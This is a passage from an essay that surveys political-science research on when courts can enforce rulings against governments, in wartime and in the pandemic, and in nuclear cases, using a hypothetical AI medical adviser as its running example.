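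The best-known account of this problem is political scientist Georg Vanberg's *The Politics of Constitutional Review in Germany* (2005), which studies the Federal Constitutional Court. The court can strike down federal and state laws. Vanberg recalls that Konrad Adenauer, later West Germany's first chancellor, wanted such a court because he believed a parliamentary majority could also be a dictatorship. But the court depends on that majority to carry out many of its rulings.

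### A court and a legislature

Vanberg's model, which he first published in 2001, treats the relationship as a game. In outline it runs as follows.

1. The legislature passes a law, and somebody challenges it.
2. The court upholds the law or strikes it down.
3. If the court strikes it down, the legislature complies or evades.
4. If the legislature evades, voters may notice and punish it.

Legislators comply with a ruling against a law if they expect to lose more from voters' reaction to defiance than they would gain by keeping the law. Judges try to predict what legislators will do, and are more willing to strike down a law when they expect compliance.

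According to Vanberg, voters protect a court only if enough of them support it and enough are likely to find out when the government evades a ruling. Vanberg calls the second condition transparency. A government can still ignore a popular court's ruling on an obscure tax rule, because too few voters would notice.

A government's record of obeying a court is weak evidence of how powerful the court is, because a court that strikes down only the laws its government is willing to lose will never face defiance.

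### An illustration with numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A court gains 1 if it strikes down a measure and the government obeys. It loses *c* if the government evades the ruling, since the measure survives and the court looks weak. It gets 0 if it upholds the measure. If *e* is the chance of evasion, striking down the measure is worth, on average:

(1 − *e*) × 1 − *e* × *c*

This is above zero only when *e* is below 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 2, the court strikes down the measure only when the chance of evasion is below one third.

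The chance of evasion depends on whether voters would notice it and withdraw their support. Suppose a government that evades the ruling loses 10 points of support if voters notice, and there is an 80% chance they will. Its expected loss is 8 points. The judges don't know how much support the government would gain by keeping the measure, and they consider every figure from 0 to 10 points equally likely. The government evades only if the gain is above 8 points, so the chance of evasion is 20% and the court strikes down the measure.

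Now suppose the measure is a permit for the medical adviser. Many voters who respect the court would forgive a government for keeping a service they depend on, so the loss if they notice falls to 5 points. The expected loss is then 4 points, and the chance of evasion rises to 60%, so the court upholds the permit even if the judges think it is unlawful.

| Situation | Points lost if voters notice | Chance they notice | Chance of evasion | Court's average result if it rules against the government |
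|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measure | 10 | 80% | 20% | +0.4 |
| Popular adviser | 5 | 80% | 60% | −0.8 |
| Popular adviser, everyone notices | 5 | 100% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Popular adviser, court only imposes conditions | 5 | 80% | 20% | +0.4 |

In the third row, everyone knows that the government has ignored the ruling, but too few people mind for publicity to help the court as it usually does. In practice, the adviser's popularity would probably also hurt the court in a second way, because the government would gain more support by keeping the adviser than by keeping an ordinary measure.

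In the last row, the court lets the adviser continue but requires a doctor to confirm each prescription. Patients keep the service, so the government gains less by ignoring this order than by ignoring a ban, at most 5 points in this example. If the judges value the conditions as much as a ban, they will impose the conditions. The threat of evasion therefore discourages a ban much more than it discourages conditions.

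### What happened in Germany

Vanberg tested the model with case studies, interviews with judges and legislators, and statistics on the published decisions of the German court's two senates from 1983 to 1995 that directly concerned a statute. The court was more likely to strike down a statute if it had held a public hearing, especially if one of the parties at the hearing argued that the statute was unconstitutional. Vanberg took hearings as a sign that the public would be watching if the government ignored the ruling.

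Two German disputes show different ways of evading a court ruling. In 1966 the court barred the state from paying for the general work of political parties, but let it repay the necessary costs of their election campaigns. The parties in parliament then voted themselves a flat sum per voter for campaign costs, some of it payable in years without an election. This was close to the subsidy the court had forbidden. All the large parties benefited and the subject was dull, so they had little to fear from voters.

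The other dispute was well known. In 1995 the court struck down a rule that put a crucifix in every Bavarian elementary school classroom. Politicians and church leaders protested, and thousands of people demonstrated in Munich. Later that year the Bavarian parliament passed a law that again put a cross in every classroom, though it let parents object and told head teachers to seek a compromise. Bavarians knew what their government was doing, and many of them wanted it. A ruling against the medical adviser would resemble this case much more than the party funding case.

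The finding on hearings has a weakness because the German court usually chooses whether to hold one, and may do so when it is already inclined to rule against the government. Krehbiel (2016), in *Institutions and the Performance of Liberal Democracy*, studied that choice and argued that courts call hearings to attract reporters, so that governments will find it harder to ignore the ruling. Of 40 top courts he compared, 27 have wide discretion over whether to hold a hearing in constitutional cases.

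One of his examples is a 2010 case in which the plaintiff argued that professors' pay in the state of Hesse was unconstitutionally low. The state and federal governments, which would have to carry out a ruling for the plaintiff, both wanted the pay law to stand. The court held a hearing, ruled in 2012 that the pay was too low, and gave the state until the start of 2013 to replace the law.

Krehbiel collected the German court's decisions from 1995 to 2013 and added Vanberg's earlier data. The court was more likely to hold a hearing when it had reason to fear noncompliance and a hearing was likely to raise public awareness. It was also more likely to strike down a law after a hearing. In the United States, by contrast, oral argument tends to favor the federal government, which sends unusually experienced lawyers. Krehbiel's results fit the idea that the German court uses publicity to protect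 itself, but they can't fully separate the effect of a hearing from the judges' reasons for calling it.

Courts have other ways of getting attention. Mexico's Supreme Court has used public relations, according to Jeffrey Staton's research, which Krehbiel builds on. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021) argue that judges can make a decision easier to follow by publishing a readable press release. Krehbiel (2019) argued in *Elections, Public Awareness, and the Efficacy of Constitutional Review* that a coming national election also makes voters more attentive, so the German court can more safely rule against the government. In his dissertation, he had found that the court struck down more laws shortly before elections, but only where noncompliance was a risk and the election came at the end of a normal term.

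None of this would help much in the adviser's case. Patients would hear of the ruling even without a press release, and if an election were approaching, any candidate could promise to restore the adviser.

### Who carries out the ruling

The danger of evasion also depends on whose cooperation the judges need. Matthew Hall's *The Nature of Supreme Court Power* (2011) divides US Supreme Court rulings into "vertical" ones, which lower courts can carry out by themselves, and "lateral" ones, which need the help of others such as school boards, governors or the president. Hall expected the Court to fail only when a ruling was both lateral and very unpopular.

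School desegregation is the standard example of a lateral ruling. The Court declared segregated public schools unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), but ten years later only about 1% of Black children in the South went to school with white children. That share rose quickly after Congress threatened in 1964 to withhold federal money from segregated schools. The Court's 1989 ruling protecting flag burning was also unpopular, but it was vertical, and judges carried it out by no longer convicting people for burning flags.

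*The Supreme Court is constrained by public opinion* (2015), Hall's summary of his later research, classifies rulings on criminal law and civil liability as vertical. It reports that these rulings tend to change behavior whatever the public thinks. Lower-court judges overwhelmingly follow the Supreme Court's precedents, though they sometimes have considerable discretion in applying them. In *The Semiconstrained Court* (2014), Hall argues that the justices hold back partly because they fear others won't carry out their decisions. If so, they should worry less about public opinion in vertical cases.

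By this reasoning, how well courts could restrain the medical adviser would depend heavily on the type of lawsuit. If a patient wins damages, a court can seize the company's assets to pay them. If a judge orders the company to withdraw the model and it refuses, the judge can fine it every day until it complies. Courts can take both steps with little help from politicians. They would need much more help to enforce an order that every federal hospital stop using the adviser, because thousands of administrators would have to change how they work, under a president who might not want them to.

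Congress can sometimes lawfully override even vertical rulings. It could pass a law protecting the adviser's maker from damages, and the courts would normally have to apply it. Voters loyal to the Court would have no reason to punish Congress for this, because it would not be defying the Court. Similarly, if a judge finds that an agency approved the adviser without the studies that a statute requires, Congress can change the statute. Judges who rely on statutes are thus in less danger of open defiance, but Congress can more easily override their rulings against a popular technology.

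### Threats to the court itself

Politicians can also target judges by proposing to add seats to their court, shorten their terms or take away the court's power to hear certain cases. Political scientists call these proposals court-curbing bills. They almost never pass in the United States, so it is odd that the justices care about them.

In *The Separation of Powers, Court Curbing, and Judicial Legitimacy*, Clark (2009) suggested that Supreme Court justices treat bills to curb the Court as information about public opinion. He interviewed three justices and ten former law clerks. One justice said that members of Congress, especially in the House, were better than the Court at judging what the public would accept. A surge of such bills might therefore warn the justices that the Court was losing public support.

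Clark's model resembles the example above with *c* set to 1. The Court gains as much from an unconstrained decision that people accept as it loses from one they reject, and it gets nothing for holding back. It should therefore go ahead if it thinks the chance of rejection is below one half. Congress knows which outcome to expect and can introduce hostile bills as a signal. But members who dislike the Court's policies have a reason to attack it even when the public is content, so an attack by the Court's usual allies should be more convincing.

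To test this, Clark compared the number of court-curbing bills introduced in Congress each year from 1877 to 2006 with the number of federal laws the Court struck down the following year. The Court tended to strike down fewer laws after years with more bills. It struck down 284 federal laws over the period, and Clark's estimates imply that it would have struck down another 143 without these bills.

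That second figure depends on the assumption that the bills caused the restraint, but some crises may have both angered Congress and made the justices cautious. Clark's main tests also don't clearly support the prediction about allies, because the estimates based on party are too imprecise. Jeffrey Segal, Chad Westerland and Stefanie Lindquist (2011) found that court-curbing bills discouraged the Court from striking down laws only when the justices had most reason to worry about its legitimacy.

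A court may also avoid a question altogether, which a count of rulings would miss. After *Brown*, the justices were reluctant to consider state bans on interracial marriage, and they did not strike them down until 1967. In the case of the medical adviser, a nervous court could hold that the citizens lacked standing, without deciding whether the adviser was too dangerous to use.

Clark's account suggests that the reaction to an early ruling could affect later ones. If a district judge suspended the adviser, members of Congress from both parties could easily please their constituents by introducing a bill to take such cases away from the courts. The judges hearing the appeal could notice the bill even if it didn't pass.

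### Governments and the European Court of Justice

The European Court of Justice, the European Union's top court, has even less force of its own, because national governments and courts must put its rulings into effect. In *Judicial Behavior under Political Constraints*, Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla (2008) examined whether its judges are influenced by the threat that a government will not comply, or that the governments together will override a ruling by changing EU law. They found that member governments' preferences had a systematic and substantial effect on the court's decisions.

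Stone Sweet and Brunell (2012), in *The European Court of Justice, State Noncompliance, and the Politics of Override*, rejected both the theory and the reading of the data. They thought the evidence favored neofunctionalism "in a landslide". Neofunctionalism is the view that private litigants, national judges and EU institutions drive European integration and that governments have trouble stopping them. Carrubba and the others replied in *Understanding the Role of the European Court of Justice in European Integration* (2012) that they had reexamined their critics' claims and found no support for them in the data.

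The disagreement is hard to settle because judges who agree with governments may not be doing so out of fear. Governments have good lawyers and may take the side that the law favors anyway. The threat of override also varies. Changing the EU's treaties requires every member state to agree, so a single government can protect a ruling that all the others oppose. Ordinary EU legislation is easier to change, usually by a qualified majority of governments.

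In most disputes, European governments want different things, which makes it hard for them to act together against the court. But if patients in nearly every member state relied on the AI medical adviser, their governments would have an unusually strong common interest in reversing a ruling against it.

### Loyalty to the court

These studies may overstate how timid courts are. As Krehbiel points out, a court that is supposed to restrain majorities will sometimes have to strike down popular laws, so it needs diffuse support, meaning loyalty that lasts even when people dislike its decisions. In the numerical example, enough loyalty would keep the penalty for evasion at 10 points even though voters love the adviser, so the court would rule against the permit.

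Judges may also damage their reputation by giving in. Schroeder (2017) argues that people accept courts partly because they believe judges decide according to law. Judges may prefer to risk defiance if avoiding it would require a ruling far from what they think is right. The example leaves this out by giving the court 0 for upholding the permit. If upholding a plainly unlawful permit gave it −1, the court would strike down the permit whenever the chance of evasion was below two thirds. At 60%, it would now rule against the popular adviser.

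A small change in what judges care about can therefore reverse the prediction, and nobody has measured these costs well. Schroeder's later paper (2018) goes further and argues that courts are generally unconstrained when they review laws, although many of their rulings have little practical effect.

The German court seems well placed to rely on loyalty. Political parties choose its judges, as in the United States, but *Is the German Constitutional Court Partisan?* (Engel 2026) found little evidence that the judges' party ties predict case outcomes. Still, the court's position is not entirely secure. In 2025, a fight broke out over new judges, shortly after the legislature had moved several of the court's basic rules into the constitution, where they are harder to change. According to the IACL-AIDC Blog's *Fear of "Supreme Court-ization"*, a month of public debate was marked by personal attacks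 and misinformation about one candidate, Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, and parliament had to postpone the election of three judges.

Partisan conflict of this kind could weaken the mechanism, since voters may excuse their own side for evading court rulings. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (2025) devotes chapters to partisan publics and partisan litigants for this reason. Democrats and Republicans in the United States now view the Supreme Court very differently, so a president whose voters distrusted the Court might lose very little by ignoring it.

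A court ruling to withdraw the medical adviser would test people's loyalty to the courts in a way that few rulings have. Someone who disagrees with a decision about party funding or professors' pay can accept it while losing almost nothing personally, but a heart patient who accepts the adviser's withdrawal gives up something that may be keeping them alive, to prevent a disaster that has never happened.

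## Courts in wars and pandemics

A government that wanted to keep the medical adviser running could tell judges that national security depends on it. Suppose the armed forces use the same model to plan their supplies, and a rival country is a few months from building a stronger one. The government's lawyers could argue that stopping for safety tests would give the rival the lead, and that the evidence is too secret for open court. Judges have heard similar arguments in many wars, and they heard many more during the COVID-19 pandemic.

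The classic American example is *Korematsu v. United States* (1944). In 1942 the army ordered people of Japanese descent, most of them US citizens, to leave the Pacific coast. The Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying, reasoning that "the power to protect must be commensurate with the threatened danger." Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, wrote that he supposed the Court would refuse to enforce such a law in peacetime. Congress apologized for the internment in 1988. In 2018 the Court called *Korematsu* "gravely wrong the day it was decided," but the same decision upheld President Trump's limits on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, again on security grounds.

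Legal scholars call the belief that courts defer to the government in emergencies the crisis thesis. Its critics usually cite *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were open. But the justices decided *Milligan* after the Civil War ended, when ruling against the army carried much less risk. For a long time, the evidence on both sides was mostly a few famous cases.

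### Rights cases in war and peace

Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, tested the thesis on all 3,344 civil rights and liberties cases that the Supreme Court decided in its 1941 to 2001 terms. They recorded whether the person claiming a right won each case. They counted World War II, Korea, Vietnam, the Gulf War and Afghanistan as wars. The Court decided 23% of the cases during these wars, according to *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, their short summary of the study.

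A simple comparison of wartime and peacetime cases would be misleading. Liberal justices controlled the Court during most of these wars, so people claiming rights could have done well in wartime even if war made every justice harsher. The cases also differed in that lower courts had ruled liberally in 30% of the wartime ones and 46% of the peacetime ones.

Epstein and colleagues used matching to compare wartime cases with similar peacetime ones. They estimated the chance that each case would come up during a war, called its propensity score, from five facts: how liberal the median justice was, whether the lower court had ruled liberally, the term, whether the decision reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and whether it came before 1975. They then paired each wartime case with the peacetime case that had the closest score, and discarded the peacetime cases left over. If the pairs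 are well matched, the war is the main known difference between them, so any gap in the results is probably due to the war. The method fails if the pairs also differ in something nobody recorded, such as the strength of the legal arguments.

The table shows how much a claimant's chance of winning changed when the country was at war.

| Kind of case | Change in wartime (percentage points) | Standard error | Matched cases |
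|---|---|---|---|
| All rights cases unrelated to the war | −11 | 4 | 814 |
| First Amendment, including free speech | −13 | 4 | 154 |
| Civil rights, including discrimination | −10 | 3 | 256 |
| Criminal procedure | −8 | 3 | 354 |
| Due process | +3 | 6 | 68 |
| Cases that arose from the war | −2 | 13 | 62 |

Other methods give an overall fall of 7 to 16 points. The largest figure comes from the strictest matching, which left only 209 cases from terms in which a war began or ended. Between 1953 and 2001, claimants won about 49% of their cases, so a ten-point fall would mean that about one in five claimants who would otherwise have won lose because of war. The effect was consistent in World War II and small in Vietnam. Epstein and colleagues also found that claimants' chances recovered after a war ended.

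One explanation for why a war would affect a case about a car search or a school is that justices think about indirect effects. When the Court considered racial preferences in law school admissions in *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg asked about a brief in which retired officers argued that the military needed such preferences to recruit a diverse officer corps. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor relied partly on that brief in the majority opinion. A lawsuit over the medical adviser could likewise become a security case if former generals told the Court that the country needs strong AI companies.

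The differences between areas of law matter because a government might invoke an emergency to restrict AI as well as to protect it. If it banned the adviser during a war and the company sued on free speech grounds, the company would be relying on the area of law where claimants' chances fell most. Wartime deference would then help to restrain the technology. Patients who challenged a secret algorithm would more likely rely on due process, as the plaintiffs in West Virginia and Houston did. The estimates show no wartime fall in due process cases, but they are a weak basis for a prediction. They rest on 68 cases, many of them about matters such as prisoners' rights or which state's courts may hear a suit.

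### Cases about the war itself

Epstein and colleagues found no detectable effect of war in cases that grew out of it, such as those about the draft, war protests or the internment of Japanese Americans. This result, in the last row of the table, surprised them most. Supporters of the crisis thesis had expected war to matter most in these cases.

They were too confident in writing that the analysis would have found any large effects. With a standard error of 13 points, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 23. A fall as large as the one in ordinary cases would be easy to miss.

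The study compared cases arising from a war that reached the Court during the fighting with those that reached it afterward. If the justices always gave the army the benefit of the doubt, even years after a war, the two groups would look the same. The similarity between the groups therefore can't show that judges treat security claims as skeptically as other claims.

To explain the difference, Epstein and colleagues conjectured that justices in a case about the war stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether the elected branches followed the proper process, above all whether Congress authorized what the president did. Liberal and conservative justices can often agree on that question. Focusing on process also protects the Court, since Congress and the president take responsibility for the policy.

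Some famous cases fit this account well. President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Court ruled against him because only Congress could authorize such a seizure. On the day it decided *Korematsu*, the Court also ordered the release of Mitsuye Endo, a Japanese American whose loyalty the government did not dispute. Congress had backed the orders to leave the West Coast with criminal penalties, but nobody had clearly authorized detaining loyal citizens.

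The statistical support is weaker. Epstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had developed the theory from the same data, so its fit with those data did not test it independently. They also checked whether the usual predictors stop predicting outcomes in war cases. The most liberal Courts favored claimants by an extra 15 points in ordinary cases and an extra 6 in war cases, but the estimate for war cases has a standard error of 12. The lower court's ruling predicted the result almost as strongly in war cases as in others.

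If the conjecture is right, a president who seized the company that makes the adviser by decree might lose in court, as Truman did. A president who first obtained a broadly worded law from Congress would probably win, and the judges might never examine how dangerous the adviser was. Judicial review of the process did not help Korematsu, because the president, the army and Congress all backed the policy he challenged.

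### When the president has most at stake

In *Voting For The President*, Howell and Ahmed (2012) asked whether war helps the president in particular. They collected more than 2,000 Supreme Court cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government, a cabinet member or the president was a party. To find the cases that mattered most to the president, they picked out the roughly 13% that the solicitor general, the government's chief lawyer at the Court, had argued in person. Their fullest model in effect compared each justice's votes in war and peace under the same president, so that changes in the Court's membership would not distort the result.

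Across all the government's cases, war made no difference to how often justices sided with the government. In the cases that the solicitor general argued, justices were 7 to 8 percentage points more likely to side with the government in wartime. Howell and Ahmed described this as just short of statistical significance. That description is generous, because a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in seven or eight even if war had no effect.

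The result became clearer when they separated cases about statutes from cases about the Constitution. In statutory cases, the government's wartime advantage was 14 to 15 points, which was unlikely to be due to chance. In constitutional cases, they found no advantage. They suggested that justices may ignore the war when they interpret the Constitution, or that those who want to rule against a wartime president may choose constitutional grounds. The difference between the two kinds of cases is uncertain, because the estimates have standard errors of about 7 and 9 points.

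Timing seemed to matter too. Howell and Ahmed compared the months just before and just after a war began and found that justices became 26 to 36 percentage points more likely to vote for the government. The shortest comparison, covering 90 days on each side, uses only 511 votes from fewer than 60 cases. Still, the results suggest that the worst time to challenge an emergency measure is soon after the emergency starts.

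However, a 2006 study by Tom Clark, which Howell and Ahmed summarize, found that judges on the federal appeals courts were more likely to rule against the government in wartime, at least outside criminal law.

These findings are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the researchers counted different things. In an ordinary rights case the opponent is often a state or city, so the Court could become harsher toward criminal defendants and protesters without favoring the federal government. Epstein and colleagues found that the federal government was no more likely to win in wartime, which agrees with Howell and Ahmed's result for all government cases. The government's wartime advantage appears only in the small group of cases that presidents care about most. The findings remain in tension on constitutional cases, since most rights claims depend on the Constitution and Howell and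 Ahmed saw no wartime effect there. But their estimate for those cases is too imprecise to rule out a shift of ten points.

In the case of the medical adviser, the statutory result is the most worrying. In peacetime, a claim that an agency approved the new version without a legally required safety study is among the easiest for a judge to accept. But that claim depends on a statute, and in a war judges would be most inclined to favor the government when interpreting statutes.

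### After September 11

Epstein and colleagues expected a long war on terrorism to push the Court sharply to the right in ordinary rights cases. Levey's 2013 dissertation, *Judging Civil Liberties During Crisis*, tested this prediction against the Court's 1994 to 2004 terms. The same nine justices served throughout, so new appointments can't explain any change.

Levey found a conservative shift after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but only in the 2001 and 2002 terms. After matching, liberal outcomes in the 2002 term were about 5 to 7 percentage points less common than they would otherwise have been. By the 2003 term they were almost ten percentage points more common, even though the United States was fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq.

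This evidence is weak because it includes only 166 cases after the attacks, spread over four terms, and because the effect of the crisis was not statistically significant in Levey's ordinary regression models. The dissertation also reports a crisis effect in criminal appeals at India's Supreme Court between 2000 and 2011, so the pattern may not be purely American.

A race to build AI could last much longer than the period in which Levey found deference, and it would have no clear start. Epstein and colleagues found their effect in wars and other major crises, but not in events that only raised the president's popularity. A government that cited the same rivalry year after year might therefore get less deference than one that faced a sudden attack. It could still win in court for other reasons, as the US government did in peacetime when it raised security concerns about TikTok.

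### Worship, vaccines and lockdowns

COVID-19 put thousands of emergency measures before judges within months. In the United States, some of the most bitter disputes concerned limits on religious services. In May 2020 the Supreme Court left California's limits in place by five votes to four, and Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that elected officials need broad latitude where the facts are uncertain. In November, after Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the Court blocked New York's limits, also by five to four. A fading emergency can't explain the change, because the epidemic was getting worse in November.

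Lower courts split along similar lines. In *Free Exercise Partisanship* (2022), Zalman Rothschild counted how federal judges voted when religious plaintiffs challenged pandemic restrictions. No judge appointed by a Democratic president sided with the plaintiffs, compared with 66% of Republican appointees and 82% of Trump appointees. The rules under review varied by state, but that variation is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

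Based on the figures, many judges seem to have deferred to emergency measures when their own political side supported them. Pandemic rules and religious freedom were both partisan issues in 2020, and AI is less so. If AI became equally partisan, a government's claim of urgency might persuade some judges and make others more suspicious, depending on who was in power.

The Court also required clearer authority from Congress during the pandemic. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), it blocked a federal rule, covering about 84 million people, that would have required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or tested weekly. The justices held, six to three, that a workplace safety law did not give OSHA power over a general danger to public health. On the same day, they voted five to four to allow a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that receive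 federal money, because they found that the statute behind it gave enough authority.

Congress could have passed the employer rule itself, but it was too divided, so the court's demand for legislation amounted to a ban. The effect of a similar ruling on AI would depend just as heavily on whether the legislature could agree on a law.

Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg's *The Bound Executive* (2021) surveyed emergency powers in more than a hundred countries and concluded that courts, legislatures and local governments had restrained national leaders more than the usual theories of emergency power predict. Some judges checked only whether a government had followed the right procedure, while others examined whether its measures went too far. Kosovo's constitutional court, for example, struck down restrictions on movement in March 2020 because the government had gone beyond what the law allowed.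 The survey is good evidence that courts often got involved, but not that governments usually lost.

### Israel's phone tracking

Most pandemic cases were about closures or mandates. In Israel, judges had to decide whether a powerful technology that the government said was saving lives could stay in use.

In March 2020 the Israeli government told the Shin Bet, its internal security service, to trace infections through people's phones. The agency's usual work, according to Michigan Public (2021), was monitoring Palestinian and Israeli extremists. The Supreme Court of Israel's *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020) describes how the system worked:

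1. When someone tested positive, the health ministry sent the Shin Bet the person's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis.
2. The Shin Bet reconstructed the person's movements over the previous 14 days and identified everyone who had been close by for more than 15 minutes.
3. It gave the ministry those people's names and contact details, with the date and place of exposure.
4. The ministry sent them a text message telling them to isolate at home for 14 days.

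Nobody could opt out. At first the government relied on emergency regulations, and the newly elected parliament, the Knesset, had no committee to oversee them. On March 19 the court ordered the tracking to stop within days unless the Knesset set up the necessary committees. It also limited the tracking to people with confirmed infections. The Knesset set up the committees on March 24, and a week later one of them approved a new authorization lasting until April 30.

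### The demand for a law

Civil rights groups and a journalists' union argued that a security service should have no role in public health. By the time the court ruled on April 26, Israel had more than 15,000 confirmed cases and about 200 deaths, and over a million people were out of work.

The statute that governs the Shin Bet lets the government give the agency extra tasks to protect "essential national security interests". The judges accepted that this could include a disease, but only if it posed a severe and imminent danger to the population. They held that the virus had posed such a danger in March.

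They then considered who should have made the decision. In Israeli law, the legislature must decide basic questions of policy and can't leave them to the government under a vague power. Court president Esther Hayut reasoned that a vague power may be enough in a sudden emergency, when there is no time to pass a law, but that this justification weakens as the weeks pass. All three judges therefore held that the March decision had been lawful and that the tracking could continue after April 30 only if the Knesset passed a law for it. By two votes to one, they also required the Shin Bet to get a journalist's consent before tracing that journalist's contacts.

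Chachko (2020), in *The Israeli Supreme Court Checks COVID-19 Electronic Surveillance*, thought the decision remarkable because the judges were willing to risk ending what the government called a key safety program in the middle of an emergency. But they did so in the least confrontational way, leaving the tracking in place for the time being and allowing the government to keep it by winning a vote. Epstein and colleagues attributed a similar approach to American justices in war cases.

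An argument for caution can favor a risky technology. Judge Hanan Melcer, the court's deputy president, invoked the precautionary principle, which says authorities may act against a possible catastrophe before they have full knowledge of it. People who want to restrain AI often make the same argument. Here the feared catastrophe was the epidemic, so the principle supported using the surveillance. If a government described losing an AI race as the catastrophe, it could use the principle against safety tests.

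The government did not stop the tracking at once. It sought authorization for another week while the Knesset considered a bill, according to *In milestone decision, Supreme Court rules Israel can't legally use Shin Bet*, a statement by Adalah, one of the groups that had sued. In July the Knesset passed a temporary law that let the tracking continue. The elected majority got the policy it wanted, as with the major federal laws in Dahl's study, but it now had to vote for that policy openly and accept conditions.

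### The 2021 ruling

The Association for Civil Rights in Israel and other groups challenged the new law in September 2020. The judges seemed to support the tracking at a hearing in October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court puts the heat on Shin Bet coronavirus surveillance*, but later told the government to justify its broad use.

On March 1, 2021, the judges ruled against the government by six votes to one. They let the law stand but, as Verfassungsblog's *Tracking Citizens* (2021) explains, limited the cases in which the Shin Bet could track people and told the government to set clear criteria. The Jerusalem Post reported that from March 14 the agency could track only patients who refused to cooperate with the health ministry's investigators or could not remember enough to help them. The judges left the long-term legality of the tracking undecided because they thought an ongoing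 crisis called for restraint.

Since the previous spring, the judges had come to fear that a temporary measure was becoming permanent. According to AFP, they also found that the ministry had become better at tracing contacts through interviews. This, together with flaws in the Shin Bet's technology, meant that the tracking now did more harm than good. As of December 2020, the surveillance had found just 7% of cases on its own, according to a Reuters report in Lincoln Daily News (2021).

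Yoav Kisch, the deputy health minister, said the Shin Bet had saved 500 lives and called the ruling "a crime against the health of Israeli citizens". Kisch was defending the government's program, so his figure deserves some suspicion. But the judges could not have been sure it was wrong, and they restricted the tracking anyway.

That makes the ruling one of the better precedents for restraining a useful technology, though the adviser would be harder to restrict. Unlike the adviser, which patients choose, the tracking was imposed on Israelis, and a text message from it could confine a healthy person at home for two weeks. The tracking also had influential critics from early on. Michigan Public reports that lawmakers and the head of the association of public health physicians opposed it on privacy grounds, and Lubell (2021) adds that lawmakers doubted whether it worked.

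The judges could also point out that human investigators were able to do most of what the Shin Bet did, so limiting the tracking did relatively little harm. There is no comparable reserve of doctors to take over from the adviser. A court might follow the Israeli example more easily if the company could keep an older, tested version running while somebody examined the new one.

The restriction came after almost a year, when about half of Israelis had already received a first dose of vaccine. When the Omicron variant appeared in November 2021, the government briefly resumed the tracking under emergency regulations.

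## Nuclear power and the particle collider

Opponents of nuclear power have sued for decades in the United States, Germany and Japan, so judges have long experience with a useful technology that carries a small chance of catastrophe. Judges have also heard claims that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. No court stopped the collider, and few kept a reactor shut for long on safety grounds. Courts had more effect when they enforced the procedures that regulators had to follow.

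### Making the regulator study the harm

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) took effect in January 1970. It requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors, was slow to apply it. Its licensing boards could ignore environmental questions unless somebody raised them. In hearings announced before March 1971, the only environmental questions anyone could raise were about radiation.

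Opponents of these rules won in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ordered the Commission to revise its rules in four respects. The court held that NEPA's goals leave agencies considerable discretion but that its procedures do not. Judges probably could not reverse an agency's final decision on its merits unless the balance it struck was arbitrary or clearly gave the environment too little weight, but they had to reverse if the agency had not weighed the environmental costs fully and in good faith. The Commission argued that the country urgently needed the electricity, but the court held that delay and expense did not excuse an agency from following the procedures.

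The Commission then stopped licensing nuclear plants for 18 months while it rewrote its rules, according to Wikipedia's *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission*. The Calvert Cliffs plant got its license in 1974 and was producing power a year later. A ruling about procedure had held up an entire industry, although no judge had found a reactor unsafe. The ruling also had little to do with catastrophe. Resources' *Calvert Cliffs* explained at the time that the Commission, which had previously looked only at radiation, now had to examine the "conventional" environmental effects of each plant.

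### The Supreme Court pulls back

The same appeals court went further in a dispute over nuclear waste. It set aside part of a Commission rule, and a license that depended on the rule, because it considered the hearings inadequate. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), holding that courts generally can't make an agency follow more procedures than the statutes require. The Court said that Congress had chosen to try nuclear energy, and that judges should not reopen that choice by demanding better hearings.

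Less than three months later, the Court decided *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). Congress had capped the nuclear industry's total liability for a single accident at $560 million, because companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. A 1957 government study had estimated that a very bad accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, more than twelve times the cap. People living near two planned plants argued that the cap deprived them of compensation without due process. They had standing to sue because the plants would warm nearby lakes and release small amounts of radiation, and probably would not be built without the cap.

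The Court upheld the cap. It noted that Congress could reasonably want to encourage private nuclear power, that experts thought an accident costing more than $560 million very unlikely, and that Congress had promised to consider further help if one occurred. The ruling suggests that a legislature could also cap the liability of the medical adviser's maker, at least if it gave victims a reasonably reliable way to claim compensation. Such a cap would further weaken the protection damages offer against catastrophe, the harm they already deter least.

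Both decisions were in line with public opinion. In national polls of the mid-1970s, about three in five Americans favored building more nuclear plants and about one in five opposed it. In June 1976, Californians rejected a ballot measure to restrict nuclear power by roughly two to one. Regular polling on reactors had hardly begun at the time of *Calvert Cliffs*, so there is little evidence of whether that ruling went against public opinion.

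In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Public support for nuclear power fell, and by 1983 more Americans opposed new plants than favored them. If the justices had been following the polls, they would probably have become harder on the industry.

### Predictions at the frontier of science

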